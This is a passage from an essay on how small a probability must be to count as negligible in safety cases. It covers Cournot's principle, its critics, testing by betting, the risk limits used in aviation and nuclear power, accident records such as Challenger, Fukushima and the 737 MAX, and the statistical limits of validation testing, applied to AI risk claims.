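The objection has some merit for a new AI system. A factory inspector knows what a bad batch looks like, but someone testing a system with new abilities has to guess how it might go wrong. A test designed around three suspected failures may have almost no chance of revealing a fourth. It would be useful to have a test that could show the safety model to be wrong without anyone first specifying how.

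We still have to decide which results belong in the standard set. For the bell curve, a natural choice is the values where the curve is lowest. These are the readings far from 0, so this choice seems to resolve Neyman's paradox without using alternative hypotheses.

The answer changes with the scale of measurement. Suppose that a second laboratory uses the same instrument, hypothesis and rule, but records 1 divided by each reading, as one might record seconds per turn instead of turns per second. Readings between −0.063 and 0.063 become values beyond ±15.9, where the new curve has fallen to about half a percent of its greatest height. Readings beyond ±1.96 become values between −0.51 and 0.51, where much of the new curve is high. When the second laboratory rejects the hypothesis at the 5% of values where its curve is lowest, it does so for almost exactly the readings that the first laboratory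 considers most ordinary.

Redhead (1974), in *On Neyman's Paradox and the Theory of Statistical Tests*, returned to the paradox after Gillies had published his rule. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* credits him with the most dramatic version of the problem, in which rival conventions can give conflicting verdicts on every possible result. This could happen if the range of readings were divided into twenty regions with a probability of 5% each, and twenty testers each chose a different region as the one that falsifies the hypothesis. Whatever the instrument showed, one tester would reject the hypothesis and nineteen would not.

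The same article proves a result in the spirit of Redhead's earlier remark that Popper demanded refutability, not refutation. Conventions ranging from permissive to strict all lead to exactly the same list of falsifiable hypotheses, so scientists can agree on whether a claim is testable while disagreeing about the level. For example, the hypothesis that a coin is fair can be falsified, but the hypothesis that it is biased cannot, because the bias could always be too small for the data so far to reveal.

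A convention can also be bad for reasons unrelated to its level. In the article's example, researchers testing a new migraine drug on 100 patients have a better than 50% chance of correctly detecting that it works. They then propose to repeat the study with 150 patients, but that chance would fall to 40%. Many standard methods can behave like this to some degree, and the article proposes that a good convention should keep such losses as small as possible. A safety regulator could reasonably demand the same, since otherwise a developer might run more tests and become less likely to discover a real problem.

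These arguments show that a regulator who chooses a probability level must also decide which results count as failures of the model and on what scale to measure them. They don't establish which level to choose.

### De Finetti and the charge of emptiness

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti objected for a different reason. His motto was "Probability does not exist", meaning that probabilities are degrees of belief and that nothing in the physical world corresponds to them.

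If he is right, Cournot's principle is a tautology. A person who assigns a failure a probability of one in a billion is already practically certain that it will not happen, because that is what such a probability means. Calling the failure practically impossible only repeats the number in words, while saying that it *will not happen* goes beyond what the person believes.

De Finetti objected strongly to that second step. In a 1970 passage translated by Shafer, de Finetti distinguishes a forecast from a prediction. Someone who makes a forecast expresses uncertainty about an outcome, while someone who makes a prediction picks one outcome and treats it as an established fact. He thought that only "magicians and prophets", and experts who should know better, made predictions. In his view, adding "I believe" or "perhaps" does not help unless the speaker turns these words into a probability.

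On this view, a developer who writes that a catastrophe is "ruled out" should delete those words and leave only the probability. This would help readers, because the phrase hides how sure the developer is. But the probability would still describe only the developer's state of mind, and a regulator wants to know about the system.

Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, accepts most of de Finetti's view but agrees that it must connect with the outside world to be more than a branch of psychology. He takes this connection from Popper. Before looking at the data, the tester names an event that the theory gives a probability of exactly 1, such as the share of heads settling at 50% in the long run. If the event doesn't happen, the theory is false. Dawid uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, so he never has to decide how small a probability must be to count as practically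 impossible.

Dawid admits that his criterion has serious drawbacks. Such a test typically takes infinitely many observations to complete, and no test of this kind can refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a single event. For example, two theories about a long series of AI releases might agree on every release except the next one, for which the first gives a probability of catastrophe of one in ten million and the second gives one in two. By Dawid's criterion, no record of what happens, however long, will refute one theory without refuting the other.

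Dawid finds this tolerable because two theories that no amount of data can tell apart will eventually make practically the same predictions, so it does not matter which one people use. That is true of the later releases, but it does not help anyone deciding about the next one, for which the two theories' predictions differ by a factor of five million.

Jean Ville, a French probabilist of the generation after Lévy, took almost the opposite view from de Finetti. Ville, whom Shafer quotes, held that a probability has a subjective meaning on its own only when it is close to 0 or 1, where it means that people are practically certain. On his view, the developer could keep the words "practically impossible". His work on betting also provided the tools for the most developed modern defence of Cournot's principle.

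### The lottery paradox

Since about the 1960s, philosophers have usually rejected the principle because of the lottery paradox. In a lottery with ten million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning. If an event that improbable will not happen, then ticket 1 will not win, ticket 2 will not win, and so on for every ticket, so no ticket will win, which is false.

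The lottery paradox shows that "practically certain" can't be treated as equivalent to "true". Joining two true statements with "and" gives another true statement, but a thousand independent statements that are each 99.9% certain have only a 37% chance of all being true. A reviewer who accepts each claim in a long safety case as practically certain, and then accepts the conclusion because it follows from those claims, makes the mistake of treating the two as equivalent.

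The statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms are among the principle's harshest critics. In a passage that Shafer quotes, they call it "a remarkably persistent fallacy, easy to swallow in the absence of rigorous thinking". They wonder whether Borel, Lévy and Kolmogorov used it to dismiss philosophical questions they did not want to confront.

Glenn Shafer, who has defended the principle for more than twenty years, thinks the earlier authors missed the paradox because they built up probabilities one at a time, as they needed them. Mathematicians now start from a complete list of outcomes with a probability for each, and only someone who starts that way is tempted to apply the principle to every outcome at once.

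Shafer takes over de Finetti's distinction but keeps a place for prediction. Every probability is a forecast, he replies, and people may single out a few of the very high ones as predictions, provided they do so in advance and the predictions are simple. They must be simple partly because people don't have time to make more complicated ones. "We cannot make 5 billion predictions," he writes, referring to the French lottery, which had more than five billion possible results if the order of the numbers counts.

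Shafer defines "simple" in terms of betting. If an event has a probability of 95%, some strategy for betting at the stated odds multiplies a bettor's money by 20 unless the event happens. The probability is simple if the strategy that proves it is simple.

The remark about five billion predictions is only half convincing as an answer to the paradox, because it relies on people having limited time, and a company could have a computer print a prediction for every ticket. The betting definition gives a better answer. To win one unit if ticket 1 wins, a bettor must stake a ten-millionth of a unit. Making the same bet on every ticket takes a whole unit, so the bettor gains nothing when one of them wins. Shafer therefore advises anyone who makes several predictions to consider the total money that the proofs require as well as their simplicity. In effect, the predictions share one budget, and a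 safety case with many claims of practical impossibility should show that together they stay within it.

### Testing by betting

Shafer (2023), in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, also uses bets to create a new kind of test. In this game, a forecaster announces probabilities and a sceptic bets against them with imaginary money. The sceptic starts with one unit and never risks more than that. The more the sceptic's money grows, the more this discredits the forecaster.

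For example, a developer might forecast that an AI model will mishandle one request in 1,000, while a tester suspects that the true rate is one in 100. The tester can bet at the developer's odds so that each mishandled request multiplies her money by 10 and each properly handled one reduces it by about 0.9%. These bets are fair if the developer is right, because she neither gains nor loses on average. If she starts with one unit of money and the model mishandles 3 of the first 100 requests, she ends up with about 416 units. If it mishandles none, she is left with 0.40.

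If the developer's forecast is correct, the chance that the tester ever turns one unit into 416 or more is at most one in 416, however long she plays. Her success is therefore at least as good a reason to doubt the forecast as observing an event with a forecast probability of one in 416. Her strategy also addresses Neyman's question about alternatives, because she bases it on the alternative she suspects. A tester who suspected a different alternative would bet differently.

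The main practical advantage of betting is that the bettor can look at the results before she decides whether to continue. The classical version of Cournot's principle does not permit this, because the tester must choose the improbable event beforehand. Shafer recalls the experiments on extrasensory perception in Joseph Rhine's laboratory, where researchers stopped testing each subject once they had a success rate they thought significant. Anyone who can choose when to stop will sometimes get an impressive score by luck. A bettor gets no such advantage, because her earlier losses still count against her.

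AI developers often test in this way for good reasons. They try some requests, see something worrying and design new tests to follow it up. A method that requires them to plan every test in advance would either stop them from following up or make their numbers meaningless.

In a 2026 article, Shafer says that how much money a bettor must win to discredit a forecaster depends on who made the bets and how. An expert's cautious bets over many rounds are more persuasive than a careless bet that happens to pay off. So the betting version doesn't supply a universal level either, although it makes the strength of the evidence easier to interpret.

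### From testing a model to relying on it

In the same article, Shafer notes that people use Cournot's principle both to predict events that have a very high probability and to discredit a theory when something happens that the theory made very improbable. Popper, Neyman and Gillies were almost entirely concerned with discrediting theories, but a safety case needs the principle for prediction.

Testers and safety-case writers reason in opposite directions. Both use a model, which here means a set of assumptions that assigns probabilities and may describe an AI system or a coin. A tester starts with an event that has occurred and concludes that the model is wrong, whereas a safety-case writer starts with a model they take to be right and concludes that an event will not occur, or at least that nobody needs to plan for it.

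Bad luck also has different consequences in hypothesis testing and in a safety case. A tester who works at the 5% level may reject a sound model by chance, but she or somebody else can repeat the test and bring the model back. If a developer neglects a catastrophe with a probability of 5% and it happens, nobody can correct the mistake by trying again. The long use of 5% and 1% levels for refuting hypotheses therefore doesn't support any threshold for ignoring a disaster in a safety case.

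The developer also needs the model to be right. The tester does not, because finding that an event was improbable under a model is informative whether or not the model is true. A probability of one in ten million in a safety case gives no assurance if it comes from a false model, and passing tests does not prove a model true, as Popper insisted of all scientific theories. Dawid allows people to use models that survive testing for prediction, but only tentatively.

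Shafer says more specifically that if a forecaster has consistently withstood a certain betting strategy, one may predict that the forecaster will withstand a similar strategy in the future. He calls this a disciplined form of Cournot's principle and admits that it amounts to assuming that the future will be like the past. The discipline comes from limiting the prediction to similar strategies. For example, if a weather forecaster has withstood years of bets about rain, that justifies some trust in their forecast of rain next week but no trust in their predictions about earthquakes.

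A claim that catastrophe has a probability of one in ten million per year has rarely been put to a serious test. A sceptic who bets on catastrophe loses a little each year until one occurs, and would lose just as steadily for a long time if the true probability were one in a thousand. People testing a claim about a coin or a migraine drug can wait for the observation that refutes it, but here the first serious evidence against the claim would be the catastrophe that the safety case exists to prevent.

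Developers can get around part of this by testing other consequences of the same model. Suppose that three safeguards stand between a dangerous request and a catastrophe, that each misses one request in 200, and that they fail independently. The model then implies that all three will miss the same request one time in eight million, and any given pair one time in 40,000. In a test environment where nothing harmful can follow, testers might send 400,000 dangerous requests and expect a given pair to fail together about 10 times. If the pair fails together 100 times, the independence assumption is wrong, and so is the figure of one in eight million, and the testers will probably have learned this without a catastrophe.

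Shafer gives a similar example from measurement. People test an instrument on known quantities, then trust it, within the same margin of error, on an unknown one. This is reasonable if the unknown quantity is of the same kind as the known ones.

If the pair fails together about 10 times, as the model implies, the model has withstood a test about pairs, and the developer may predict that it will withstand more of them. The prediction extends to a failure of all three safeguards only if that failure is similar enough to a failure of two, which depends on how the safeguards work. There may be a kind of request, too rare to have appeared among the 400,000, that defeats all three for the same reason.

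## 1960s to 2020s: the numbers that aviation and nuclear power adopted

From the 1960s onwards, regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations wrote numerical limits for catastrophic failures into their standards. Every new design needed a decision, so they could not wait for philosophers to agree on how small a probability is small enough. Both industries now have records long enough to compare some of their predictions with what happened.

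### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation's limit of about 10^-9 (one in a billion) per flight-hour applies to each "catastrophic failure condition". A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever faults caused it. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually through the loss of the aircraft.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this figure to the certification of Concorde. British regulators reached it in three steps:

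1. In the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours, or 10^-6.
2. They roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. All catastrophic system failures together should therefore stay below 10^-7 per flight-hour.
3. Checking this total hazard by hazard proved too laborious. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9.

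All three inputs are round numbers, and accounts of the first input differ. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade magazine article, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten per cent of that is four per ten million hours, which the regulators then cut to one because new aircraft ought to be safer. Both accounts end at 10^-9, but under the first account new systems only have to match the existing record, while under the second they have to be four times better.

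The assumption of 100 conditions matters more. If an aircraft had 1,000 conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, which is the rate the calculation started with for all causes combined. In practice many conditions probably lie well below the limit, which leaves some room for error. The FAA may also accept a calculated probability of 3 × 10^-9 as being "on the order of" 10^-9.

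American regulators adopted the British figures in 1982 and have kept them since. The FAA justifies this on the grounds that aircraft designed under these rules have been acceptably safe in service. That is a good reason to keep the figures, but the safety record reflects the rules as a whole, so it provides little evidence of what would have happened with a threshold of 10^-8.

### What "extremely improbable" means

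American law requires catastrophic failure conditions in aircraft to be "extremely improbable". According to the FAA, this means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type, and that its probability is 10^-9 or less per flight-hour.

Whether the two agree depends on the exposure. The following table assumes that each aircraft flies 60,000 hours in its life and that failures are independent.

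| Fleet | Total flight-hours | Chance that one given condition, exactly at the limit, ever occurs | Expected occurrences if 100 conditions are at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 aircraft | 30 million | 3% | 3 |
| 5,000 aircraft | 300 million | 26% | 30 |

With the smaller fleet, an engineer can reasonably expect never to see a given condition, but she cannot reasonably expect to see none of the 100. This is the lottery paradox again. With the larger fleet, even a single given condition has about a one in four chance of occurring. The FAA states that its numbers are neither goals nor expectations for the accident rate, so it evidently does not expect manufacturers to use the whole allowance.

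The FAA will not accept a calculated probability of 10^-9 if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also tells designers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. If one broken bolt would bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer therefore can't defend the design by arguing that the bolt almost never breaks.

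The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the previous version of the guidance, made a narrow exception for very unusual cases, in which engineers could judge that a single failure was "not a practical possibility". The reasoning had to be so obvious that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure "simply would not occur". A record without such failures could support this judgement but could "never be enough" on its own. The 2024 version still allows an exception where the physics of the failure is implausible enough. This exception, which involves no number, is the closest that aviation comes to Cournot's physical impossibility.

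Engineers can reach a figure of 10^-9 per flight-hour by multiplying larger probabilities. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup has a hidden fault at most one thousandth of the time, and the main system fails once in a million flight-hours. If the two are independent, both are out of action at most about once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can estimate both figures from service data, but nobody could test the complete system for long enough to measure such a low failure rate.

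Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If a main system and its backup share a design flaw, they may both fail at once, so the aircraft has to survive that event however low its calculated probability. A reviewer applying this rule to the earlier example of three AI safeguards that each miss one request in 200 would treat them as one safeguard until the developer showed that their failures were independent.

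Aviation regulators do not apply this arithmetic directly to software. The FAA explained in 1988 that nobody can feasibly assess how many errors remain in a program after design and testing. Developers instead follow a prescribed process of specification, review and testing, which is more rigorous when an error would have worse consequences. Passengers' lives therefore depend on software that no one has shown to have a probability of failure below 10^-9.

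### Farmer's line and the totals that followed

Early nuclear regulators sorted accidents into "credible" ones, which a reactor had to withstand, and "incredible" ones, which designers could ignore. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, rejected this division in 1967. He saw no logical place for the boundary, since an incredible accident may be a combination of ordinary faults. He wanted designers to consider the whole range of accidents and make the larger ones less probable.

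Farmer drew a line on a graph of an accident's probability per year against the amount of radioactivity it released. Accidents below the line were acceptable. The line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic scales, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. A line that kept the product of probability and release constant would have required it to be only ten times as rare.

Critics soon noticed a weakness in the line. According to *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, a letter in a nuclear engineering journal, Farmer meant the line to apply to a single accident sequence, and he estimated the total risk by assuming that only a few sequences would lie near it. Others added up the risk along the whole line. The difference matters because analysts choose what counts as one sequence. If a pipe break is twice as probable as the line allows, an analyst can list breaks in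 the left and right halves of the pipe as two sequences, each exactly on the line, without any change to the plant.

Later targets apply to totals, which removes this loophole. The usual measure is core damage frequency, the yearly probability that a reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged, summed over all the accident sequences that analysts have identified. A 2024 safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives a typical goal for new plants of less than 10^-5 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 10^-4 for core damage and 10^-5 for a large early release of radioactivity. The release benchmark is lower because a damaged core does not harm the public as long as the containment, the strong building around the reactor, holds.

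### "Practically eliminated"

The IAEA wants nuclear designers to assume that the core will melt, even though other precautions make this very improbable, and to build a containment that can withstand it.

Some accidents would defeat the containment as well. The reactor vessel might burst, for example, or fuel might melt during a shutdown while the containment is open and workers can't close it in time. If such an accident would cause an early or large release that no reasonable measure could mitigate, the IAEA requires that it be "practically eliminated". Designers can do this by making the sequence of events physically impossible or by showing, with high confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

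The first route removes the hazard, while the second leaves a small probability that the designer treats as zero for some purposes. A reader who learns only that an accident is "practically eliminated" can't tell which route the designer took.

Designers must prevent severe damage to spent fuel in its storage pool altogether, so they do not have to design the containment to withstand it. But the IAEA states that practical elimination does not remove the need for emergency planning, and evacuation planners must still consider a large release.

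### How much of this is Cournot's principle?

Practical elimination by the second route is close to Cournot's principle, because engineers name an improbable event in advance and then design part of the plant as if it will not happen. Aviation's verbal definition of "extremely improbable" is equally close, because it treats the life of a whole fleet as a single trial.

But neither industry relies on the principle alone. Aviation regulators do not accept it for single failures, and nuclear regulators keep emergency plans in case it turns out to be wrong. In effect, regulators in both industries let designers stop adding one kind of precaution once a failure is improbable enough, provided that another kind remains.

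The 10^-9 limit began as a tolerability threshold, because the British regulators derived it by dividing up a total risk that they were prepared to tolerate. But they divided the total so that nobody would have to add the parts up again. Once a manufacturer has shown that a condition is below the limit, the condition's remaining probability can be left out of any sum, so the limit works much like a practical-impossibility threshold.

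British regulators of industrial risk are more explicit that they tolerate some of the risk they quantify. They use three bands, based on an individual's risk of death. For a member of the public near a nuclear plant, a risk above 10^-4 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 10^-6 is "broadly acceptable" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Between those levels, regulators tolerate the risk only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. In the lowest band, they do not usually require further reductions, but the operator must still keep the risk there.

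IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades them by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. At level 4, an emergency system needed at most once a year may have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when needed. A system that works continuously may fail dangerously between 10^-9 and 10^-8 times per hour. The standard does not let engineers claim figures below these ranges for a single system. This limit works in the opposite direction from Cournot's principle, because it restricts how small a calculated risk engineers may rely on.

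| Standard | Figure | Unit | Counted or dropped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, all catastrophic system failures (Concorde) | 10^-7 | per flight-hour | Counted |
| Aviation, each catastrophic failure condition | 10^-9 | per flight-hour | Derived as a counted risk, then in effect dropped |
| Farmer's line | Falls as the release grows | per year, for each accident sequence | Counted |
| Core damage, US benchmark | 10^-4 | per reactor-year | Counted |
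| Core damage, typical goal for new plants | 10^-5 | per reactor-year | Counted, and designers assume a melt anyway |
| Large early release, US benchmark | 10^-5 | per reactor-year | Counted |
| Practical elimination | "Extremely unlikely" | stated in words | Dropped from the design of the containment, kept in emergency plans |
| UK, unacceptable above | 10^-4 | deaths per person per plant-year | Counted |
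| UK, broadly acceptable below | 10^-6 | deaths per person per plant-year | Counted, usually without further action |
| IEC 61508, level 4, occasional use | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | per occasion | Counted |
| IEC 61508, level 4, continuous use | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | per hour | Counted |

Some of these figures look further apart than they are because their units differ. A year has 8,760 hours, so a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour is about 10^-5 per year of continuous running. Aviation's limit for one failure condition is therefore close to the nuclear goal for all core damage in a new reactor, though a crashed aircraft and a melted core are very different losses. If an aircraft had 100 failure conditions at the limit, their combined rate would be almost 10^-3 per year of continuous flying.

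### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle. Managers said about one in 100,000, while working engineers said closer to one in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one.

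By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in 1.1 million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been. One in 1.1 million is too unlikely to be bad luck, so the managers' figure was wrong, probably by a factor of more than 100.

Two losses are much weaker evidence of what the correct figure is, because they are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any risk between about one in 550 and one in 19 per flight. These calculations also treat the risk as constant, although NASA redesigned parts of the shuttle after *Challenger*.

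The record before the accident was even less useful. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of such a record was 79% if the risk per flight was one in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it was one in 100,000, as the managers estimated. The 24 successes therefore gave little reason to believe the managers' estimate over the engineers'.

### Melted reactor cores

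In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study, a large American project led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have since run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we should expect about one melt.

The three well-known accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If one accident was expected, the chance of three or more is about 8%, which is low, but not low enough to refute that expectation. However, three reactors melted down at Fukushima, bringing the total to five melted cores, and the chance of five or more independent meltdowns would be only about 0.4%.

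The second calculation, though it looks damning, wrongly treats the Fukushima meltdowns as independent, when the same tsunami disabled the power supplies of all three reactors. The meltdowns show that analysing one reactor at a time can miss a cause that strikes several together. Counting accidents instead of cores avoids the mistake but hides how much worse Fukushima was than an accident in which only one core melts.

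The comparison may also be unfair. The study examined two American plants, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet design with different physics and no comparable containment, so including it tests a claim that Rasmussen's team did not make. With so few accidents, including or excluding one changes the result considerably. Even if all three accidents are counted, the true rate could be anywhere from about one per 32,000 reactor-years to one per 2,300.

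Even if the nuclear industry had never had an accident, its history of 20,000 reactor-years would be too short to confirm that reactors meet the current design goal of 10^-5 accidents per reactor-year. The chance of such a record would be 82% if reactors met the goal, but still 14% if they were ten times worse.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. In both cases, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

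Boeing had classified an unintended activation of this software in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic on the current scale. Under the FAA's guidance, a major failure condition may have a probability of up to about 10^-5 per flight-hour, ten thousand times the limit for a catastrophic one. The rule against catastrophic single failures does not apply to major conditions, so the software could act on one sensor's reading at a time.

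The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it. The FAA did not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. Under the guidance then in force, manufacturers could therefore take full credit for a correct response, in effect giving it a probability of one, if it required no exceptional skill or strength and the crew had time for it.

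The mistake here, unlike the one at NASA, was in judging how severe the failure would be, which determined the probability limit that applied. Even if Boeing had accurately estimated how often the sensor would fail, the aircraft would still have been unsafe. Two crashes are too few to estimate how often crews would have failed to respond correctly, but they showed that a correct response could not be assumed.

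The US Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification. As that law required, the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them, but it still does not require a probability of crew error.

### What these industries had

Aviation regulators arrived at 10^-9 by dividing an observed accident rate into shares. Catastrophic AI failures have no observed rate to divide, so an AI developer who adopts 10^-9 is using a figure derived from aviation accidents.

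Aircraft and reactors also change slowly. Airlines fly the same type for decades, and when a manufacturer modifies it, the FAA expects an assessment of what the modification affects. The FAA accepts comparison with earlier systems if the function, technology and use are all closely similar. AI developers replace their models within months, and retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the purpose of the retraining. We may therefore learn little about a new model from experience with the previous one.

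Engineers also know how metal fatigues and how often pumps and valves fail, and they can combine these rates because they understand how the parts are connected. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. It resembles the software that aviation regulators exempted from their probability calculations, except that developers train a model instead of writing it to a specification that reviewers could check line by line. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision, but they still want companies to define how much risk is too much.

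Finally, aviation's one-in-a-billion limit was meant to cover only accidents. The FAA requires an analysis to consider external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, which have no steady rate that engineers could look up. Many of the AI catastrophes that worry developers would begin with someone who wants to cause one.

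## 1986 to 2026: why testing cannot show extremely low failure rates

Nobody can test a complete aircraft system for long enough to confirm a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour. This limit follows from simple arithmetic and applies to any system that testers can only observe from outside.

### Three divided by n

A system with a failure probability of p per test passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were high, the system would probably have failed somewhere along the way, so a clean run counts against high values of p. Setting the chance of a clean run at 5% gives the highest value that the results still allow at the usual 95% level of confidence:

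(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 0.3%, because any system with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

The same formula works for hours of operation. Showing a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one unit. The illustrative limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch came to one failure in ten million billion uses for a system used a billion times a year. A laboratory running a million tests a second would need about 950 years without a failure to show that the system met this limit.

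At 99.9% confidence the bound is 6.9/n, so supporting the same failure rate takes little more than twice as many tests as at 95%. But each tenfold reduction in the claimed failure rate multiplies the number of tests by ten.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single unit would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years on average to produce a failure, and these systems are so expensive that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

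They found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. An emergency system that seldom has to act might come close to this. But slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and somebody must decide whether each answer was right. An expert may take longer to judge whether an AI model's answer is dangerous than the model took to produce it.

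Testers normally fix the faults they find, which should lower the failure rate. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this improvement using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take over 300,000 years.

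Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and once programmers have fixed them, only those that rarely cause failures remain. In data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

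### What a clean record entitles anyone to believe

An upper confidence bound is not the probability that a system will fail. To get such a probability, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' theorem, which combines a person's belief before the test, called the prior, with the results. They began with an observer who has almost no opinion beforehand and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, this observer should think that the chance of another s hours without one is

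t/(t + s).

The chance that the system runs for as long again without failing is therefore 50%. The chance falls to 9% for a run ten times as long and 0.1% for one a thousand times as long. Someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate must see a billion hours without failure before they can expect a 50% chance of a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers usually have some reason to trust their methods. They therefore consider an engineer who will accept a system if it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but who can test it for only 1,000. In their example, she must already put that chance at 46% before the test, because 1,000 hours without failure raise it by only four percentage points.

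The effect is just as strong for more extreme claims. Suppose three reviewers disagree about whether a system fails once in a billion hours or once in a million.

| Initial belief in "once in a billion" | After 100,000 clean hours | After 3 million clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.95% |

A hundred thousand hours of testing is more than eleven years, and it barely changes the three reviewers' views. Three million hours bring their views closer together, but only because the alternative failure rate they are considering is a thousand times higher. To distinguish one failure in a billion hours from one in a hundred million, they would need about a hundred times as much testing.

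So a developer who claims a one in a billion failure rate after a modest test is mostly stating a prior. The prior may be good, but a reviewer needs to see the grounds for it, because the test results add very little.

The developer's track record is one possible ground for confidence in a system. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of n earlier projects, an observer who began with no opinion about the method should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the projects were alike and that each earlier system was shown to be as reliable as required. Littlewood and Strigini also found that combining a good track record with a failure-free test supports a somewhat stronger claim, but still not one as strong as required.

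*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) concluded that the pair's basic message still held almost two decades later. Littlewood and Strigini thought it absurd to apply one limit to every system. They had never proposed a fixed failure probability, such as 10^-4, below which no claim could be credible, though other writers had credited them with one. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation and the program that checks the results can be trusted.

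*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding level. However, another part of the standard recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Several versions of one program

Redundancy seems to offer a way to show extremely low failure rates without testing for them directly. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority vote. The system fails only if at least two programs fail on the same input. If their failures are independent, that happens on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then establish each program's failure rate with a few million tests and calculate the system's rate by multiplication.

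*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every version.

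Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Twenty-three versions, including six that never failed, were each right more than 99.9% of the time.

Their failures were far from independent. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of those cases. One version from Virginia failed 323 times, and a particular version from California also failed on all of those cases. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same case.

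About half of the faults they found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically fine, but a computer rounds its numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. The program by the person with the most experience programming such systems shared several faults with other programs.

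According to Littlewood and Strigini, this can happen even if the programmers have no influence on each other, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each version gets a tenth of the hard inputs wrong and all the easy ones right. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually fail together on one in 10,000.

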